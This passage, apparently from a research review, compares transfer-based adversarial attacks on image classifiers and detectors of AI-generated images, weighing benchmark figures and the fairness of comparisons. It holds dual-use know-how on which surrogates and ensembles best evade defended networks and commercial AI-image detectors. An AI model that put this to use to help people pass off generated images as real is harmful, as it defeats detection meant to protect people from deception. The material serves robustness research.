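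Many of the weakest attacks score between 39% and 41%, which suggests a clean error of about 39%. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports a close figure for a similar network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 60.59% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, or an error of 39.4%. The training method and test images differ, so the match may be partly luck.

If the network misclassifies 39% of images without any attack, those errors account for 94% of DI's score, four fifths of L2T's and nearly two thirds of OPS's 60.9%. DI would then fool about 4% of the images the network originally got right, L2T 16% and OPS 36%. DRA, which scores 70.8%, would fool about 52%.

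The randomised-smoothing network shows the same pattern. I-FGSM scores 26.2% on it, and most attacks score between 27% and 45%. OPS reaches 69.4% and DRA 85.7%.

OPS does better than DRA against the other three defences, with success rates of 98.1% versus 93.2% on HGD, 92.5% versus 86.4% on NRP, and 88.9% versus 75.3% on DiffPure. All three defences process the image before an ordinary classifier labels it, which suits an attack that averages over many kinds of processing. Adversarial training and smoothing change what the classifier itself responds to, so an ordinary surrogate approximates it less well, however many copies of the image the attack uses.

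The choice of defended model can also hide differences between attacks. In August 2026, Liang and colleagues tested five augmentation attacks, including the block-based SIA and their own PIA-Mix. Success rates ranged only from 40.9% to 43.5% on one adversarially trained network, but from 46.0% to 65.3% on an Inception-v3 trained with ensemble adversarial training.

### Targeted attacks

Images that the victim misclassifies anyway rarely receive the one label, out of 1,000, that a targeted attack aims for, so the victim's ordinary errors no longer inflate the score. Wang and colleagues ran these attacks for 300 steps. The table averages their success rates, in per cent, over groups of victims:

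| Attack | Seven unseen ordinary networks | HGD | Other four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 77.6 | 86.8 | 1.5 |
| Everywhere | 54.0 | 56.3 | 0.6 |
| CFM | 47.6 | 54.2 | 0.4 |
| DeCoWA | 25.9 | 27.5 | 0.1 |
| OPS | 23.7 | 70.0 | 42.4 |

Everywhere is designed to make targeted attacks by planting the target class in many small regions of the image. CFM mixes the surrogate's internal features with those of clean images during the attack. L2T wasn't designed for targeted attacks, but it beats both on the unseen ordinary networks. In the 2017 competition, by contrast, Huang found that augmentation severely weakened targeted attacks even on the surrogates. L2T uses far more steps and a much richer set of augmentations than Huang did, though the benchmark doesn't show which of these matters more.

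Almost every targeted attack scores near zero on the four defences other than HGD. This supports the estimate above, since most of the 40% to 50% score on the adversarially trained network disappears when the attack must produce a specific wrong label. But targeted attacks are harder in general, so targeted and untargeted scores are not directly comparable.

OPS is the exception, with 45.2% on the adversarially trained network and 36.3% to 48.8% on the other three. These figures look doubtful because OPS produces the target label only 13.0% to 34.3% of the time on unseen ordinary networks. It would have to steer every defended network more successfully than any of these, which no other attack does. More likely, the OPS scores on defences count any wrong label as a success, since 45.2% is close to what untargeted attacks achieve on the adversarially trained network. The result needs repeating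 before anyone relies on it.

### Robust networks make strong surrogates

DRA's results suggest that the choice of surrogate may matter more than augmentation when the victim is adversarially trained. Awad and colleagues tested this with adversarially trained surrogates. They adversarially trained 36 architectures with a budget of 2/255 and also collected ordinary versions of them. For the transfer test, they chose four small surrogates and eight larger victims, using both versions of each.

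The attack was MIG at 16/255, with 20 brightness levels per gradient. These are the victims' average accuracies on 2,000 ImageNet images:

| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

With the same attack and budget, switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained victims by 35 percentage points, but that of ordinary victims by only about 6.

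Ordinary surrogates still do better against some victims with closely related architectures. Attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduce an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45% accuracy, compared with 11.95% for attacks made on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The same happens with a small and a large EfficientNet, and with a small and a large vision transformer. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate of a similar architecture, but an adversarially trained surrogate is safer when the architecture is unknown.

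Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object, so an attack that disrupts those parts for one network also works on others. They illustrate this idea, but don't test it, with a few maps of influential pixels. In these maps, an adversarially trained DenseNet responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responds to feathers and background. The adversarially trained networks were also only mildly robust. A 20-step white-box PGD attack at 5/255 left the ResNet-50 with 8.15% accuracy, so these results may not carry over to more robust surrogates.

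They also do not show that heavy augmentation would help much on such a surrogate. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because Jiang and Chen found that random resizing usually made the gradients of adversarially trained networks noisier.

### Ensembles of AI-image detectors

PGD without augmentation can also transfer well if the attacker has enough suitable surrogates. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) attacked seven detectors of AI-generated images, computing each attack on six of them and testing it on the seventh. The perturbations aimed to make the detectors classify generated images as real and real ones as generated.

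They measured success by the relative fall in AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen generated image higher than a randomly chosen real one. If the AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the attack success rate is 75%. This measure differs from the misclassification rates used elsewhere.

They compared PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD) and the common weakness attack (CWA), which looks for a flat peak where the surrogates' separate peaks lie close together. All three took ten steps. The average falls, in per cent, were:

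| Budget ε | PGD | APGD | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70.6 | 72.0 | 85.7 |
| 16/255 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 89.6 |
| 32/255 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 89.5 |

CWA beat PGD on all seven detectors at 8/255 and 16/255. At 32/255 its average lead nearly disappeared, and on one detector it did much worse, reducing AUROC by 70.9% compared with 88.9% for PGD. Part of this narrowing must be a ceiling effect, since several detectors had little AUROC left to lose. APGD gained only 1.2 to 1.5 points over PGD. Its main advantage comes from adjusting the step size over a long run, and ten steps leave little room for that.

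The ranking also changes with the task. In the ImageNet benchmark of Wang and colleagues, CWA averaged 59.7%, well below the 66.8% of the basic ensemble attack. Their results hardly support their conclusion that methods which adjust the weights or regularise the gradients beat equal weighting. Of the four methods they cite, only AdaEA did better than the basic attack, by 0.3 points. Eddoubi and colleagues cite another benchmark, TransferBench, in which a plain average of the losses did about as well as the more elaborate ensemble attacks, or better.

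The mix of surrogates strongly affected how well the attacks worked on the detectors. At 16/255, PGD computed on a single detector built on CLIP, a large image-and-text model, lowered the AUROC of two convolutional detectors by at most 5.5%. Using six surrogates from several families lowered the AUROC of the same two detectors by 73.5% and 87.0%.

Testing on one held-out detector from a related group still overstates how well attacks transfer. When Eddoubi and colleagues tested images made on all seven detectors against nine others, the drops in detector performance at a perturbation limit of 16/255 ranged from 12.6% to 81.1%. In a small trial with 50 generated images, accuracy fell from 66% to zero on one commercial service, Sightengine, and from 60% to 44% on another, HIVE.

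These attacks used no augmentation, and ordinary processing weakened some of them. On the three CLIP-based detectors, the attacks lowered AUROC by between 86.5% and 97.6% without JPEG compression, and by between 45.2% and 67.2% with it. Averaging over transformations might preserve the effect, but Eddoubi and colleagues expect it to reduce transfer to unseen detectors. They didn't test this, and on ImageNet such averaging usually improves transfer. Their expectation is still plausible, because these detectors may depend on faint pixel patterns that resizing or blurring destroys.

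### Are the comparisons fair?

The largest problem is unequal computation. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, OPS computes 200 gradients per step, while DI computes only one. DEM, an older attack in the ImageNet benchmark, uses the same family of resizing-and-padding transformations as DI but averages gradients over several copies with different resizing factors. It scores 68.1%, compared with DI's 49.6%. Seven of the fifteen newer augmentation attacks score lower than DEM, and three of those also score lower than DI. A paper that compares a new multi-copy attack with single-copy DI can therefore report a large gain without having found a better transformation.

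Among gradient-refining attacks, too, some newer methods, such as AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, score well below the older VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier work compared attacks unfairly. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-Based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* likewise argues that some methods need more reasonable and thorough evaluation. But a low score in a shared benchmark doesn't prove that a method is poor, since its designers may have tuned it for other conditions.

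The fairest test of augmentations is the comparison by Liang and colleagues, which uses 20 copies per step for each attack. The attacks still differ in running time, with PIA taking 0.74 seconds per image and SID 1.22.

An attacker can also compute the extra gradients on more surrogates. When Liang and colleagues used four convolutional surrogates instead of ResNet-50 alone, PIA-Mix's average success rate on four transformer-based victims rose from 71.5% to 88.1%. OPS reached 86.7% on the same victims with ResNet-50 alone. If every copy passes through all four surrogates, PIA-Mix computes 80 gradients per step, fewer than half as many as OPS. Heavy augmentation may therefore not be the best use of computation for an attacker who has several networks.

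Using the gradients for more steps seems to help much less. For the detector ensembles, increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 30 changed the success rate by at most 4.6 points. Giving a simple attack as many gradients as OPS would therefore not guarantee a fair test, because the attack may not be able to use them effectively.

None of the comparisons here give OPS, MEF and DRA the same total computation, and it isn't obvious how to count it. DRA does most of its computation once, when it fine-tunes the surrogate, and can then attack any number of images with ordinary gradients. OPS repeats its extra computation for every image, so the better choice depends on how many images the attacker has.

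Tuning can matter as much as the choice of attack. In the detector study, PGD at 8/255 succeeded 64.8% of the time with the best step size and 40.1% with one five times as large. At 16/255, the best step size was three times the best one at 8/255. Eddoubi and colleagues chose the step sizes for PGD and reused them for APGD and CWA, which may put those two attacks at a disadvantage.

The networks' weights and input sizes also affect the results. The torchvision library now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and these networks are more robust than the older versions. Wang and colleagues recommend that everyone use the newer weights. Results from different papers may not be comparable even when the network names match. For example, MI-FGSM computed on ResNet-50 at 16/255 fools MobileNet-v2 53.4% of the time in Wang and colleagues' benchmark and 82.7% of the time in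 tests by Liang and colleagues. The two studies also use different image and step sizes, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the weights.

Many researchers test the attacked images as floating-point numbers, without saving them as image files. A real attacker has to send a file, and saving one rounds every pixel value to one of 256 levels. Eddoubi and colleagues tested both versions on nine detectors and found that saving the images as PNG files changed the success rate by at most 0.5 points, so rounding seems to be a minor problem at budgets of 8/255 or more. Lossy formats such as JPEG can weaken attacks much more.

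Finally, a transfer result is weak evidence of how a network would fare if the attacker had its weights. The adversarially trained DenseNet-201 of Awad and colleagues is about 64% accurate on clean images. White-box PGD reduces that to 9.71% with a budget of only 5/255, while a transfer attack from an ordinary DenseNet-121 leaves 46.60% even with a budget of 16/255. The same transfer attack leaves 6.85% when the surrogate is an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The 46.60% figure could make the network look safer than it is, because the ordinary DenseNet-121 was a poor surrogate.
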